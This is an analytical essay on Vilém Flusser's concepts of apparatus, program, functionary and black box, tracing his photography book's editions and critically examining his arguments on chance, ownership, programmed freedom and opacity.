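# Vilém Flusser's concepts of apparatus, program, functionary and black box

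## What Flusser meant by an apparatus

Vilém Flusser (1920–1991), a philosopher of communication and media, used the term "apparatus" for a large class of modern devices and institutions that process symbols automatically. He took the photographic camera as his model for them. In his account, an apparatus plays through a program, which is the set of combinations it can produce. The person who operates it, whom he called a functionary, knows what goes in and what comes out but not what happens inside, so the apparatus is a black box to that person.

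Flusser came from a family of Jewish intellectuals in Prague. He fled in 1939, first to London and then to Brazil. His parents, sister and grandparents died in concentration camps. He taught philosophy and communication theory in São Paulo and moved back to Europe in the early 1970s, as Sjoukje van der Meulen (2010) recounts in *Between Benjamin and McLuhan*.

### The book and its purpose

Flusser sets out the four concepts mainly in one short book, whose history Marc Lenot reconstructs in *Für eine Philosophy of Caixa Preta*. The photographer and publisher Andreas Müller-Pohle met Flusser at a symposium in 1981 and suggested that he turn his scattered essays on photography into a book. The German text came out in 1983. Flusser then wrote an English version himself, *Towards a Philosophy of Photography* (1984), and a heavily reworked Portuguese one, *Filosofia da Caixa Preta* ("Philosophy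 of the Black Box", 1985). For a new German edition in 1989, he replaced 48 words at the end of the chapter on the apparatus with 275. Most English readers know the book only through Anthony Mathews's translation of the 1989 German text, published by Reaktion Books in 2000, which uses "functionary" where Flusser's own English has "functionnaire".

On 30 July 1983, a few months after the German edition of the book appeared, Flusser wrote to the Swiss writer Felix Philipp Ingold that he had mostly wanted to define the apparatus and the program. "Photography has only served as a pretext", he added, though he had tried to stay true to it. The letter, which Lenot quotes from the Flusser Archive, was written in hindsight, and the introductions of 1983 and 1984 name photography as the subject, but other evidence supports Flusser's account. He had been more interested in video before he met Müller-Pohle,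 and the theme of photography came with the commission. In the English version he changed the title of the third chapter from "Der Fotoapparat" (the camera) to "The Apparatus", and in the Portuguese preface he used the word "pretext" in print. So it seems fair to judge the book first by its definitions and second by its remarks on photographs.

Flusser defines a technical image as "one produced by an apparatus", such as a photograph, a film or a television picture. He calls it a third-degree abstraction. A painting abstracts from the world, a text abstracts from images, and a photograph abstracts from texts, because the optics and chemistry behind the camera exist first as scientific writing. On this view, the green of a lawn in a colour photograph is an image of the concept "green" in a chemical theory, and only very indirectly an image of the lawn.

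In the book's lexicon, Flusser defines information as "an improbable configuration". Its opposite is redundancy, the repetition of what people already know. A leather shoe carries a good deal of information because an animal's skin is unlikely to take that shape by itself, while an apple on a plate carries less because it looks much as it did on the tree. A holiday snapshot that repeats thousands of earlier ones is redundant, and Flusser leaves most snapshots out of his analysis for that reason. Van der Meulen reads this as a reply to Claude Shannon, the engineer who in 1948 defined information as a measurable quantity regardless of what a message is about. On this reading, Flusser treats information as a quality instead. The two ideas may be closer than that, because Shannon's measure also rises as a message becomes less probable. But Flusser does not assign probabilities to photographs,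 so a critic has to judge by eye whether a picture is informative.

### From tool to machine to apparatus

Flusser starts from the Latin verb *apparare*, to make ready, and compares it with *praeparare*, to prepare. For him, a preparation waits patiently for something, while an apparatus "makes itself ready for something", like an animal about to spring. He concedes at once that etymology cannot supply a definition, and this etymology contributes little to his argument beyond the next chapter's picture of the photographer as a hunter.

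He then classifies an apparatus as a cultural object, meaning something people have made. Biologists borrow the word when they speak of the digestive apparatus. Some cultural objects are goods for consumption, and others are tools for producing those goods. Tools take things out of nature and give them a new form, or "inform" them. Scissors that cut an apple from a tree inform the apple very little, while needles that turn hide into shoes inform the hide a lot. Tools also extend and imitate parts of the body, as a hammer does the fist and an arrow the finger.

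Machines are tools that engineers build with the help of scientific theory. They arrived with the Industrial Revolution. A craftsman sat among his tools and could exchange one for another, but in a factory the machine stayed in place while workers came and went, so people became the variable in the relationship instead of the constant. Machines were also so expensive that few could own them, and society divided into capitalists, who took the profit, and proletarians, who served the machines.

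Flusser turns every stage of this history into a question about the camera. He asks whether it is a kind of needle, given how much information photographs carry; whether it is an artificial eye, built on a theory of optics; whether people work as a function of it, as they do with machines; and whether there are "photo-proletarians" and "photo-capitalists". He calls these good questions, and rejects outright only the idea that the camera is an artificial eye. He agrees that apparatuses inform, that they rest on science, that people act as a function of them, and that interests are hidden inside them. But the questions belong to an industrial society, whose basic category is work, and the photographer does not work in that sense. When the shutter closes, the landscape is unchanged, and the photographer has produced a surface that carries symbols. Flusser holds that automation is the essential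 feature of apparatuses, and that an analysis in terms of labour and property (he has Marxism in mind) misses this.

Automation alone cannot separate an apparatus from a machine, since a power loom also runs largely by itself. Nor does automation make ownership irrelevant, because the loom's owner still matters. Flusser's separate case against asking who owns an apparatus depends on his theory of programs. His distinction between apparatus and machine holds up better if one reads automation together with two other criteria from the same chapter, work on symbols and the simulation of thought.

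Flusser treats automation as something apparatuses develop towards, so a given apparatus may be only partly automatic. He writes that apparatuses were invented to be "independent of future human intervention", yet he admits that most of them still need people. A satellite camera takes its pictures without a person, for example, which an ordinary camera in 1984 could not do. The lexicon fits this reading, since it defines an apparatus simply as "a toy which simulates thought" and uses a separate word, "automat", for an apparatus that necessarily runs through a program by chance.

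Symbols distinguish apparatuses from machines more clearly. A machine changes things, while an apparatus exists "to change the meaning of the world". Writers, painters, composers, accountants and administrators have always made symbolic objects, such as texts, scores and budgets, which people read or take into account but do not use up. This work used to be marginal. In Flusser's view, apparatuses now do most of it, and because budgets and plans determine what workers make, the people who service the apparatuses help control work from outside it.

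When Flusser says that an apparatus simulates thought, he means the model of thought he finds in René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, not what psychologists describe or what people notice when they observe themselves. In this model, thought consists of clear and distinct concepts, and to think is to combine them like beads on an abacus. Each concept stands for a point in the extended world, so a mind with a concept for every point would know everything. But the points of the world run together without gaps, while the concepts have intervals between them, so they miss most of the world. Descartes hoped that God and analytical geometry would make up for this.

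Flusser argues that an apparatus succeeds where Descartes failed because it has a universe of its own. Every photograph in the photographic universe corresponds to some combination of elements in the camera's program. But this reverses the direction of meaning, since concepts were supposed to refer to the world and photographs now refer to concepts in the program. Flusser can call an apparatus both omniscient and stupid because its omniscience covers only what its program already allows.

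The correspondence is easy to see in a computer, as Flusser himself says, because a digital image is a combination of separate values. A camera of the early 1980s is a worse example. Its shutter speeds come in steps, but its focusing ring turns smoothly, and two exposures with identical settings give different photographs if the lens points at different things. Flusser can keep the one-to-one match only by counting whatever is fit to be photographed as part of the program. He does so, but then it is hard to believe that the program is a stock of clear, separate elements that somebody fed into the camera. Lenot reports that the passage Flusser added in 1989 returns to the simulation of thought and explains why digital thinking takes precedence over linear thinking.

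### The camera as prototype

Flusser does not want to stop at cameras. His argument for going further takes up a few lines at the head of the third chapter:

- All apparatuses have certain characteristics in common.
- The camera is an apparatus, so it has those characteristics too.
- The camera is simple enough for an observer to find them there, as if in an embryo.
- An analysis of the camera will therefore reveal the character of apparatuses in general, including microchips, which are too small to grasp, and administrations, which are too big.

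These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. The camera has every trait that all apparatuses share, but it also has traits that some apparatuses lack, such as a lens, which a tax office does not have. To tell which traits are shared, we must already know what an apparatus is, and the analysis of the camera was supposed to tell us that. Flusser partly acknowledges this problem. He writes only that the shared character "may be supposed", and his introductory note offers the book's definitions as working hypotheses. On that reading, the camera suggests traits that apparatuses might share, and each one still has to be tested on chips and offices.

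There is also some reason to think that Flusser formed the concept of the apparatus on computers and bureaucracies and later applied it to the camera. For Van der Meulen, the book is original because Flusser rethinks photography through the computer, and the concept is some twenty years older than the book. Rainer Guldin, in *Golem, Roboter und andere Gebilde*, traces it to a 1963 essay on Franz Kafka, in which a man finds that an all-powerful, negligent and incompetent administration has forgotten him. In a 1965 newspaper essay, "Do funcionário" ("On the functionary"), Flusser's examples of an apparatus are a computer, an automatic lathe and a department in an administration. If so, the step from cameras to offices is smaller than it looks, and the camera gives the general theory little independent support.

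Flusser's definition of an apparatus excludes language. He considers whether a writer is a functionary of an apparatus called language, since a writer combines words much as a photographer combines settings. But he concludes that language "is not a true apparatus", because it does not simulate an organ and no scientific theory went into making it. A word processor that combines words by chance may use language as if it were an apparatus.

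A government office meets part of the same test. It handles symbols, taking in forms and issuing decisions, and it arguably simulates thought, since it reaches those decisions by combining separate items under rules. But states collected taxes and kept registers long before there was a science of administration, so the objection about scientific theory, which helped to rule out language, counts against many offices too. Flusser nevertheless lists administrations among the "immense" apparatuses and calls the political apparatus the softest of all. He might reply that a modern ministry applies theories of statistics or organization, but he does not make this argument.

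Flusser's use of the word changed somewhat over time. In 1965 he counted a lathe that turned iron bars into screws as an apparatus. By his 1984 definitions, a thing that shapes metal is a tool, or at most an "intelligent tool" that carries out symbolic instructions. Guldin finds that Flusser repeatedly widened and reinterpreted the term. In the last chapter of the 1984 book, even the cosmos appears as an apparatus, with the big bang as its input, although Flusser offers this as an example of how photography has taught people to think. Throughout these changes, an apparatus, whether a chip or a tax office, takes in material, combines it by rule and gives out a result, and the people in and around it cannot see through the process.

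The word "automatic" is a difficulty because it means different things for a device and an office. In a device, it means that the parts move without a person. In an office, it can only mean that the staff follow the rules so closely that it hardly matters who they are. But a clerk, unlike a circuit, can still refuse or lose a file on purpose. Flusser's conclusions about machines that run by themselves therefore need a further argument before they apply to people who only behave like such machines.

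### Foucault's and Agamben's apparatus

Translators also use "apparatus" for the French *dispositif*, so English readers meet the word in Michel Foucault and Giorgio Agamben too. In a 1977 interview in *Power/Knowledge* (1980), Foucault applies it to a mixed collection of discourses, institutions, buildings, laws, scientific statements and moral propositions, or more exactly to "the system of relations" among them, which takes shape in response to an urgent need. A camera could be an element of such a system but hardly the system itself. Foucault looks for a strategy, often one that no single person devised, whereas Flusser looks for a program. Agamben begins from Foucault but, in the lecture *Quel Est Dispositif?* (2009), widens the term to anything able to capture, steer or control the behaviour of living beings, including prisons, confession, pens, computers, mobile phones and perhaps,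 first of all, language. Flusser excludes language because he considers how a thing came about and what it simulates, while Agamben considers what it does to those who live with it. Guldin still sees a kinship, since both concepts are close to Martin Heidegger's view that technology is never merely a means. Agamben argues in *What is an Apparatus?* that every apparatus shapes or dissolves the subject who uses it, so nobody can use one "in the right way", and he proposes returning to common use what apparatuses have captured. Flusser, however, thinks a user can still act within the game by playing against the apparatus, which means making it produce something not foreseen in its program.

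## Program: chance combinations and the programs above them

In his lexicon, Flusser defines a program as "a game of combinations with clear and distinct elements". As in chess, the rules determine which moves are possible but not which ones a player makes. He calls a program's unrealized possibilities "virtualities". A camera's program contains every photograph the camera could take, a stock he describes as "large, but not infinite". Each informative photograph uses up one virtuality and adds one picture to what he calls the photographic universe, while a photograph that repeats an earlier one uses up none.

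The artist John Hilliard once played a very small program through to the end. In *The Camera That Ate Itself*, Fuller (2005) describes Hilliard's *A Camera Recording Its Own Condition* (1971), for which he used a camera to photograph its own reflection at every combination of seven apertures and ten shutter speeds. The seventy prints form a grid from blank white in one corner to solid black in the opposite one. Almost a third are completely black, and the camera is visible only in the prints between the two extremes. A seventy-first picture could only have repeated one of the others. Hilliard could finish because the scene in the mirror barely changed. If he had pointed the camera at a street, each of the seventy settings would have given a new picture whenever somebody walked past.

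The full stock of possible pictures is finite for a digital camera. A grid of a thousand by a thousand dots, each in one of 256 greys, allows 256 to the power of a million pictures, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Most of these pictures would look like static, and the stock would be the same for every camera with that grid, so we learn little about any particular camera from the number. Flusser sets a tighter limit with his rule that the program covers only what is fit to be photographed. *Appareil et caméras chez Vilém Flusser*, a French critique in the journal Flusser Studies, calls this idea of the photographable questionable. One problem is that nobody can inspect the stock in advance. If we say after every surprising photograph that the program must have contained it, then the idea of a program doesn't rule out any photograph.

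Flusser is also inconsistent about what makes a photograph informative. In his third chapter, an informative photograph realizes a possibility hidden in the program. In the eighth, it is a picture that the program did not contain. The first definition fits his idea that photographers gradually exhaust a program, and the second fits his idea of freedom.

### Dice and atomic war

Flusser gives his fullest definition of a program in that eighth chapter, where he sets human intervention aside to describe a fully automatic program. His example is a game of dice. Nobody can foresee a single throw, but in the longer run, he says, every sixth throw must be a "1". This is not literally true, since the chance of throwing six times without a "1" is (5/6)^6, or about 33%. For 25 throws it is (5/6)^25, or about 1%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero without reaching it. The share of "1"s also settles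 near one sixth. So "must" here means a probability as close to certainty as anyone likes, provided that the throws continue and the die stays the same.

A die also differs from the camera in that throwing a "1" does not use up that possibility. The two examples fit together better if we count only throws that show a new face. The first throw always does, but the last missing face takes six throws on average, out of an average of 14.7 to see all six faces. A program played by chance would likewise produce new pictures quickly at first, then more and more slowly as repeats became more common. This matches Flusser's remark that photographers have already explored some regions of the camera's program so thoroughly that new pictures from there are redundant.

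He then makes a much bigger claim. If the program of some apparatus includes an atomic war, the war will come about by accident, but "it will definitely occur at some point". Whether this follows depends on how the risk develops over time. The figures below are illustrations and not estimates of the real danger:

| Yearly risk of war | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | About 63% within a century (1 − 0.99^100) and over 99% within five centuries |
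| 1% at first, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | Certain in the end, but the odds become even only after about 10^30 years |
| 1% at first, then half as much each year | Below 2% for all time, because 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on never adds up to 2% |

The inference therefore holds when the yearly risks add up without limit, but it fails when they shrink fast enough, so an event can be possible at every moment without being inevitable.

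Flusser's argument also requires the program to run for long enough, as an earlier definition of his makes explicit. Wojnowski, in *Telematic Freedom and Information Paradox*, quotes it from *Post-History*, a book of lectures published in Brazil in 1983. In it, Flusser defines a program as "every system in which chance becomes necessity", and says that even the least probable virtuality comes about "if the game will be played for a sufficiently long time". The Hungarian art archive Artpool reproduces a passage on the end of history in which Flusser says that particles have collided for sixteen billion years, making something as complex as a nervous system a "necessary coincidence". A ministry of defence has far less time, and governments may dismantle it or its weapons long before the unlikely combination occurs.

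The book also gives a more plausible account than the dice of how such a war might start. Flusser writes that the American president who finally pushes the button only adds the last grain to a heap of earlier partial decisions. If so, the risk in a given year depends on what many people have already decided, and they can raise or lower it. His warning is then a useful reason to change the program, but it no longer supports the word "definitely".

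### Purpose, cause and chance

The essay on programs in *Post-History* places this idea in a short history of world views. The bookshop San Serriffe describes the whole book as an attempt to make "program" the key term of the present, as "nature" was for the seventeenth century and "progress" for the nineteenth. According to Wojnowski, Flusser distinguishes three ways of seeing existence. People who believe in destiny see events as steps towards a goal, such as the Last Judgement, and ask how far free will can resist God's plan. People who think in terms of causes see every event as the effect of earlier ones. They can feel free only because there are too many causes to trace and the effects are too hard to predict. In the programmatic view, events are chance realizations of what a program makes possible.

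Costa, in *Do Funcionário e de suas implicações*, explains why Flusser thinks the third view, the programmatic one, pushes out the other two. Purpose and cause share a linear structure, running from motive to goal or from cause to effect, so a believer could also be a physicist. The programmatic view absorbs both and treats cause and effect as chance that people have misread. According to the Flusser Club's *Chance* entry, this view draws on the biologist Jacques Monod's *Chance and Necessity* (1970), which argued that evolution proceeds through accidents, with no external force steering it.

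But probability does not have to replace causes. A die lands as it does because of how it was thrown, and the probability of one sixth summarizes many such throws. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year, and an investigator can still find that one of them burned because someone left the stove on. Flusser's claim that no plan need lie behind an outcome is easier to defend. If he also means that no one's action caused the outcome, or that no one could have prevented it, he needs a separate argument.

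### The hierarchy of programs

Flusser finds two interwoven programs inside the camera. One makes the camera produce images automatically, and the other lets the photographer play. A satellite camera has only the first. Behind these two he sees the program of the photographic industry, which programmed the camera, then that of the industrial complex, which programmed the photographic industry, then that of the socio-economic complex, "and so on". A program that programs another is a metaprogram. He says every program must have a metaprogram, so there can be no ultimate program, and the hierarchy is "open towards the top".

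Flusser asserts, without argument, that each program must have a metaprogram. A series of programs could instead loop back on itself, or begin with something that nobody programmed, as biological evolution did if Monod is right. His examples also get vaguer higher up the series. A manufacturer programs a camera when its engineers decide which shutter speeds it will have, but it is much less clear how a "socio-economic complex" programs an industry, unless the phrase stands for many separate pressures such as prices, laws and tastes.

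According to Fuller, Flusser never clearly separates programs from metaprograms, and the relation between them is "simply one of scale, or of order". Fuller compares the hierarchy to the nursery rhyme about the old woman who swallows a fly, then a spider to catch it, then bigger and bigger animals, until nobody can find the fly. Fuller concludes that a critic need not look for the first program or the last, and can follow any program or combination of programs as far as it explains something. On this reading, the missing top level is not a problem because explanations don't have to reach it.

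The levels do not always form a single hierarchy. In *Post-History* Flusser describes a film director whose work has to suit the film industry, the government, urban traffic and a religious apparatus at the same time. Citton (2019), in *Post-scriptum à Post-histoire*, quotes him calling the director "a programmed programmer" (in French, *un programmeur programmé*). Citton concludes that Flusser's world is cybernetic, meaning that feedback matters in it at least as much as command from above. Wojnowski similarly reads the programs as forming networks, whereas Flusser's own English book describes a hierarchy. That book gives some support to both readings. Flusser sets out the hierarchy in the third chapter, but in the eighth he says that each apparatus feeds on the program of another, and that together they form "a kind of super black box composed of a multitude of black boxes".

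### Feedback and distribution

The clearest link between the levels is the market for cameras. Advertising, in Flusser's phrase, programs people to buy a camera, usually the latest model. The industry learns from the pictures they take and from specialist press reports on how they use their cameras, then makes the next model cheaper, smaller and more automatic. Flusser calls this "the essence of post-industrial progress" and adds, "Democracy." The joke is bitter, since the buyers influence the next camera without deliberating about it.

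This feedback undermines Flusser's comparison with dice, because manufacturers redesign cameras between models to suit buyers, while a die stays the same from throw to throw. Monod's biology offers a better comparison, in which chance supplies the variations and selection keeps some of them. In the camera market, selection favours whatever sells, because the people who run the firms want a profit. Somebody with a different aim, such as a public agency that wanted cameras to last for fifty years, would learn something else from the same buyers.

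Photographs reach the public through a second set of apparatuses, which Flusser calls channels. He sorts them by three ideals: truth for scientific journals and news magazines, goodness for political and commercial posters, and beauty for galleries and art magazines. Any actual picture has something of all three. A photograph of a moon landing may move from an astronomy magazine to an American consulate, then to a cigarette poster and finally to an art gallery, and its meaning changes from scientific to political to commercial to artistic. Flusser concludes that the distribution apparatus gives a photograph its "ultimate meaning" for the person who sees it.

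The example shows that a channel can change what a picture is for, but not that the channel determines everything the picture means. The gallery's visitors still see an astronaut on the moon, and someone who suspected a fake would still have to examine the negative. But Flusser is right that critics who ask whether a photograph is art often overlook how far the choice to show it in a gallery has already settled the question.

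Photographers work with the channels in mind. A newspaper photographer takes pictures that the newspaper will print, partly to reach its readers and partly to get paid. The photographer may also try to smuggle in artistic or political concerns. In Flusser's example, the newspaper's staff may notice this and publish the picture anyway, because it enriches the newspaper's program. *Post-History* extends the pattern to conversation. Mass media send out information, people talk about it, and the media then use the talk to adjust what they send. In the passage that Citton quotes, this kind of dialogue produces new information only for the apparatuses.

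Political apparatuses receive less attention, and Flusser mostly treats them as programs without much hardware. Among them, he says, value belongs to those who control the software rather than those who own hard objects. He traces a newspaper photograph of the war in Lebanon to the newspaper's program, and then to that of the political party behind the newspaper. He does not explain how a party's program resembles a stock of combinations, or what would count as exhausting it. A party writes its program down and can debate it and vote to replace it, which nobody can do with a camera's shutter. The two kinds of program share only a name, unless the party's members merely carry out what its organization makes possible.

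### The argument against ownership

Flusser therefore concludes that to ask who owns an apparatus is "to ask the wrong question", and that we should ask who programs it and who exhausts its program. He gives three arguments. First, every program serves a higher one, so no one can program an apparatus purely for private purposes. Second, the value lies in the program, not the object. A camera buyer pays mainly for the camera's ability to take pictures, just as a chess set is worth playing with because of the rules and not the wood. If the wind tears an advertising poster, the agency that made it loses no power, since it can print another. Third, apparatuses run independently of human decisions, so nobody can own them at all.

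The first argument sets the standard too high. The owner of a farm must also deal with prices, weather and banks, and still owns the farm. The second argument shows that owning objects matters less than it did, but people can own programs too, through patents, copyrights and shares in companies. The agency can reprint its poster because it controls the image, which is a kind of ownership. The third argument would be the strongest if its premise were true, but Flusser says that most apparatuses still need people. His description of a fully automatic program deliberately leaves out human intervention, so he cannot use that description to show that human intervention has no effect.

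Flusser states the main objection fairly. A Marxist critic would say that people invented apparatuses to free themselves from work, that capitalists then took control of them, and that criticism should expose the interests they now serve. In photography, these would be the interests of Kodak's shareholders, the advertising agencies and eventually the whole industrial and military complex. A humanist critic would add that describing cameras and offices as "super-human" titans hides the people behind them.

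Flusser replies that apparatuses are "sub-human", since they only simulate thinking in a simplified form. He says they have become so automated that their inventors' original purposes are no longer visible, and that human decisions now follow from what the apparatuses produce. He thinks the critics prefer to look for hidden interests because this spares them from studying how the black boxes work and finding new categories for them, and he says that the critics hide the danger by doing so.

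Flusser goes further in his attack on the Frankfurt School, the group of German social theorists known for their critique of mass culture. He accuses them of "paganism of the second degree" because they look behind the magic of images and find even more mysterious powers, such as capitalism, which are supposed to have programmed everything in bad faith. He says they cannot accept that programming is "a stupid, automatic, unintentional process". Costa reports that Flusser is even blunter in *Post-History*, where he calls all current cultural criticism an anachronism because there is nobody behind the apparatuses.

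This is unfair to most Marxists, whose argument does not depend on a conspiracy. Marx thought that competition forces capitalists to seek profit whatever they personally want, which is close to Flusser's idea of people who carry out a program they did not choose. The two sides disagree less about intention than about who gains and who can change things. The critics have the better case here, because the board of a camera company can withdraw a model and the owner of a newspaper can dismiss its editor, while photographers and readers can do neither. Two recent papers in Flusser Studies, *Most-historical Apparatus* and *The Generative AI Factory*, take the critics' side when they trace automated systems to institutional power and to political and economic choices.

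Flusser is right, though, that a new owner may change very little. If a state took over a camera factory and kept its designs, its advertising and its way of learning from buyers, people would probably go on taking the same kinds of photographs. Exposing the shareholders would not have shown anyone how to change this, so a critic has to study the program as well as its owners.

His alternative also has difficulties. He says that power has moved from owners to programmers, and gives the example of Japan, which has few raw materials and whose strength rests on programming and data processing. Yet he also calls the programmers functionaries of a metaprogram. Toister (2020), in *Horizontal Against Vertical*, reads him as giving toolmakers, or "information programmers", the power of decision. In the 1986 passage that Toister cites, Flusser is more cautious and says only that people now believe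 toolmakers have it. In another text that Toister quotes, Flusser foresees a classless "society of programmers who are programmed". Programmers can both hold power and be programmed if they have power over the users of a program but are subject to whoever sets their task. But an owner can have power in the same way, so the fact that something constrains the owner too is no reason to stop asking who the owner is.

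Flusser also uses the word "intention" inconsistently. In his fifth chapter, he lists what a camera's program intends: to turn its virtualities into images, to use a photographer for this, to distribute the images so that society supplies feedback, and to produce better photographs. Three chapters later, he says that apparatuses work in an "unintentional, stupid and uncontrollable way". The simplest solution is to read the list as a description of tendencies, as when a gardener says that a plant wants light. On this reading, the camera has no aims that oppose the photographer's, and the photographer struggles against a design that the manufacturer's engineers chose and could have chosen differently.

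## The functionary and the black box

A photographer can point a camera, set the distance and shutter speed, and press the button to get a picture without knowing how the camera and film turn light into an image. Flusser bases his idea of the functionary on this situation. In his account, the functionary controls the apparatus from outside, through its input and output, while the apparatus controls the functionary through "the opacity of its interior".

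Because control runs both ways, Flusser treats photographer and camera as a single unit. He explains this most briefly in his *Letter to the Editor of Leonardo* (1986), written to the art journal about the German photographer Gottfried Jäger. With a tool or a machine, either the person or the device stays fixed while the other varies, but with an apparatus neither is fixed. The apparatus does what people want, and people "can only want to do what the apparatus can do". Flusser praises Jäger for paying at least as much attention to how the apparatus works as to his own intentions, and for seeking a creative interaction in which neither controls the other.

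The sentence about wanting is false if taken literally. People wanted colour photographs long before any camera could take them, which is one reason colour film exists. Flusser needs only the weaker claim that people who spend enough time with a device start to want the things it does well.

### Programmed freedom

In the 1984 book, Flusser describes how a camera's settings divide space and time into regions, such as close, medium and distant views, bird's-eye and children's views, and quick glances and long stares. The photographer moves between these regions like a hunter and hesitates at each border over how to adjust the camera. The photographer seems free to catch a subject from below in a fraction of a second, for example, and the camera carries out that choice. Flusser calls this "a programmed freedom" because the photographer can choose only among the camera's categories.

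Flusser says the same about subjects and purposes. Anything can be the subject, from a flea to a galaxy, as long as the photographer turns it into a "situation", an arrangement whose meaning lies in the relations between its elements. To take a political photograph, a photographer must first decide what they mean by politics and then translate that into settings. Flusser concludes that the photographer's artistic, scientific and political criteria are already in the camera's program, at least roughly.

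This conclusion goes too far. Someone who photographs children working in a factory has to choose a lens, but the reason for going to the factory comes from outside the camera. Limits alone also don't make a freedom suspect. A piano has only 88 keys, but they don't determine what a pianist expresses. Flusser needs evidence that the camera steers people as well as limiting them, for example that photographers with very different backgrounds end up with similar pictures. He claims that cameras impose the same categories in the West, in Japan and in poorer countries, and that a uniform mass culture results, but he does not compare any photographs from these places.

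### From the snapshot to the button

The snapshot-taker comes closest to being a mere part of the camera. Flusser says that snapshot-takers delight in the complexity of a device they do not understand and want it to become ever more automatic. He calls camera clubs "post-industrial opium dens" and says that snapshot-takers feel blind without their cameras. In his view, the album of a trip to Italy shows where the camera stood and what it did there, but nothing of the traveller's own experience. Documentary photographers differ little from them, since they look for new scenes but always photograph them in the same way.

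This is harsh, and it depends on whose knowledge counts. A picture of a baby on a blanket may add nothing to the photographic universe, but a grandmother on another continent may learn from it that the baby can sit up. Flusser defines information as what is improbable, and a picture that is predictable to a critic who has seen thousands like it can still be improbable to her.

The experimental photographer, at the other end of the scale, looks for new ways of seeing, as a chess player looks for an unplayed move, and knows that the camera's program is the problem to work on. Flusser adds that even experimental photographers do not fully realize they are dealing with the question of freedom.

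The press photographer who smuggles political concerns into a newspaper stands somewhere between the two, since the editors may notice this and still print the picture for the newspaper's own benefit. Flusser blames critics for hiding this struggle between photographer and newspaper. A critic who discusses the picture as "political photography" without mentioning how the newspaper chose and used it becomes a functionary too.

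Flusser says much less about the bank clerk and the president. He claims that every functionary's action breaks down into small, separate decisions, whether the person works at a bank counter or can launch nuclear weapons. But a clerk may follow a rule without knowing its purpose, while a president who orders a nuclear strike knows what it will do, even without understanding the missiles or remembering all the earlier decisions that led there. We can therefore infer from the word "functionary" that someone acts within a system, but hardly anything about how much that person understands.

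Flusser also accuses functionaries of "bad faith", meaning that they hide from themselves something they know. His example is a person who buys a toothbrush because a poster has made cavities seem like an evil power. This person can read, and knows that a toothbrush is an ordinary product with a history, but suppresses the knowledge. Otherwise, Flusser says, the person could not buy toothbrushes, file papers or fill out forms. The example is silly, since brushing one's teeth prevents cavities and a well-informed person has good reason to do it. The idea behind it matters more, because it means that the functionary's blindness is partly self-inflicted.

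### Kafka

Flusser defines functionaries as people who "dominate a game for which they cannot be competent", then adds a one-word sentence, "Kafka." He had explained the reference much earlier in the essay "Waiting for Kafka", dated 1967 in the collection *Writings*. The essay describes Kafka's forgotten man, who tries in vain to make the bureaucracy recognize him. The higher powers in Kafka delay punishment because their administration is overorganized, not out of mercy, so an official who looked inside this black box would find a muddle.

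In *Flusser and Kafka*, Bastos compares the functionary with Josef K., the hero of *The Trial*. The court arrests K. without giving a reason, but he keeps his job and attends hearings on Sundays so that they do not interrupt his work. K. believes he is still free, and Bastos argues that the functionary has the same illusion.

The comparison fits K. only in part, because he has no control over what the court does, whereas photographers usually get the picture they want. The guards who arrest him are closer to Flusser's definition of a functionary. They describe themselves as junior officials who barely understand an identity document and have nothing to do with the case beyond watching K. for ten hours a day. They have an order and a prisoner, but they know nothing about what happens between the accusation and the verdict.

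### Two kinds of opacity

Flusser gives two reasons for calling the camera a black box. He first says that its possibilities exceed what all photographers together could ever realize, so nobody can see through it completely. He then moves, without a break, from how many things the camera can do to how it does them, and says that the photographer does not know what goes on inside it.

Knowing how a system works is different from being able to exhaust its possibilities. In chess, nothing is hidden, and a beginner can learn all the rules in an afternoon. But each side has 20 possible first moves, which makes 400 combinations after one move each, and no player will ever get through all the games that follow. Conversely, someone can try all four settings of a sealed box with two switches and a lamp in a few seconds without finding out how it is wired.

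Flusser comes close to drawing this distinction himself. In his seventh chapter he calls the camera the opposite of chess, because chess has a simple structure and is hard to play well, while a camera has a complicated structure and is easy to use. But he does not correct the third chapter, where the photographer plays with the camera much as others play chess. Bastos prefers the seventh chapter's claim and reads Flusser's later black box as inaccessible because it is complex, not because anything keeps people out.

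Only one of the two kinds of opacity can be removed. A photographer who doesn't understand the camera's mechanism could learn it from a course in optics or an afternoon with a camera repairer, and the engineers at the factory already understand it. The other kind remains for everyone, including the engineers, because nobody can take all the pictures the camera makes possible.

The distinction also weakens Flusser's claim that opacity dominates the functionary. A chess player who knows every rule still can't move a bishop sideways, and an engineer who designed the shutter still can't set it to a speed it doesn't have. So programmed freedom does not depend on ignorance, though ignorance stops people from noticing the limits or seeing that somebody could change them.

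### Ashby's black box and Flusser's "whitening"

Flusser took the term "black box" from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, where it was used more optimistically. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, made the term central to the field. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he explains how an engineer investigates an unknown electrical system by feeding in a regular signal at one frequency, recording what comes out, repeating the test at another frequency, and eventually deducing some of the system's properties from the pattern. A biologist may instead put a piece of meat near an ants' nest and watch what happens without interfering again. For Ashby, people can learn a good deal about a black box from the outside, as children do when they work out which movement of a handle opens a door.

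The later cybernetician Glanville (2017) goes further in *Darkening the Black Box*, insisting that nobody can open the box at all. He traces the idea of the black box to a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In his account, observers find a pattern linking input to output and judge it by whether it works, not whether it is true. The pattern comes partly from the observers, since it results from their interaction with the box.

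Flusser says that every critique of technical images must aim at "whitening" the inside of the black box, and that without this we remain illiterate about such images.

Yet Flusser never takes a camera apart. He looks at a photograph and asks how far the photographer has bent the camera's program to their own intentions, and how far the camera has deflected those intentions. He is inferring from output, so in practice his method resembles Ashby's more than the word "whitening" suggests. It is also harder, because an engineer can change the input and try again, while a critic usually has only the finished picture. If a portrait is blurred, the photographer may have wanted the blur, or the shutter may have been too slow. Flusser concedes that the two factors are separable only in theory and that only a series of photographs can reveal a photographer's intentions. A critic could learn more by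 giving the same camera to ten people with different aims and looking for what their pictures had in common.

A camera is also a black box to some people but not others. The repairer can open it, so Glanville's rule does not apply, and the photographer could learn what the repairer knows. Flusser's demand is reasonable if it means that critics should learn how the devices work before they write about the pictures, but less so if it means that they should see everything a camera could ever do.

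### Playing against the apparatus

In his last chapter, Flusser asks where there is room for freedom if programs run by chance and everything comes to nothing. He finds four answers in what photographers do:

- People can outwit the apparatus, because it is stupid.
- They can smuggle human intentions into its program.
- They can force it to produce something improbable that nobody could foresee.
- They can despise the apparatus and its products, and concentrate on information instead.

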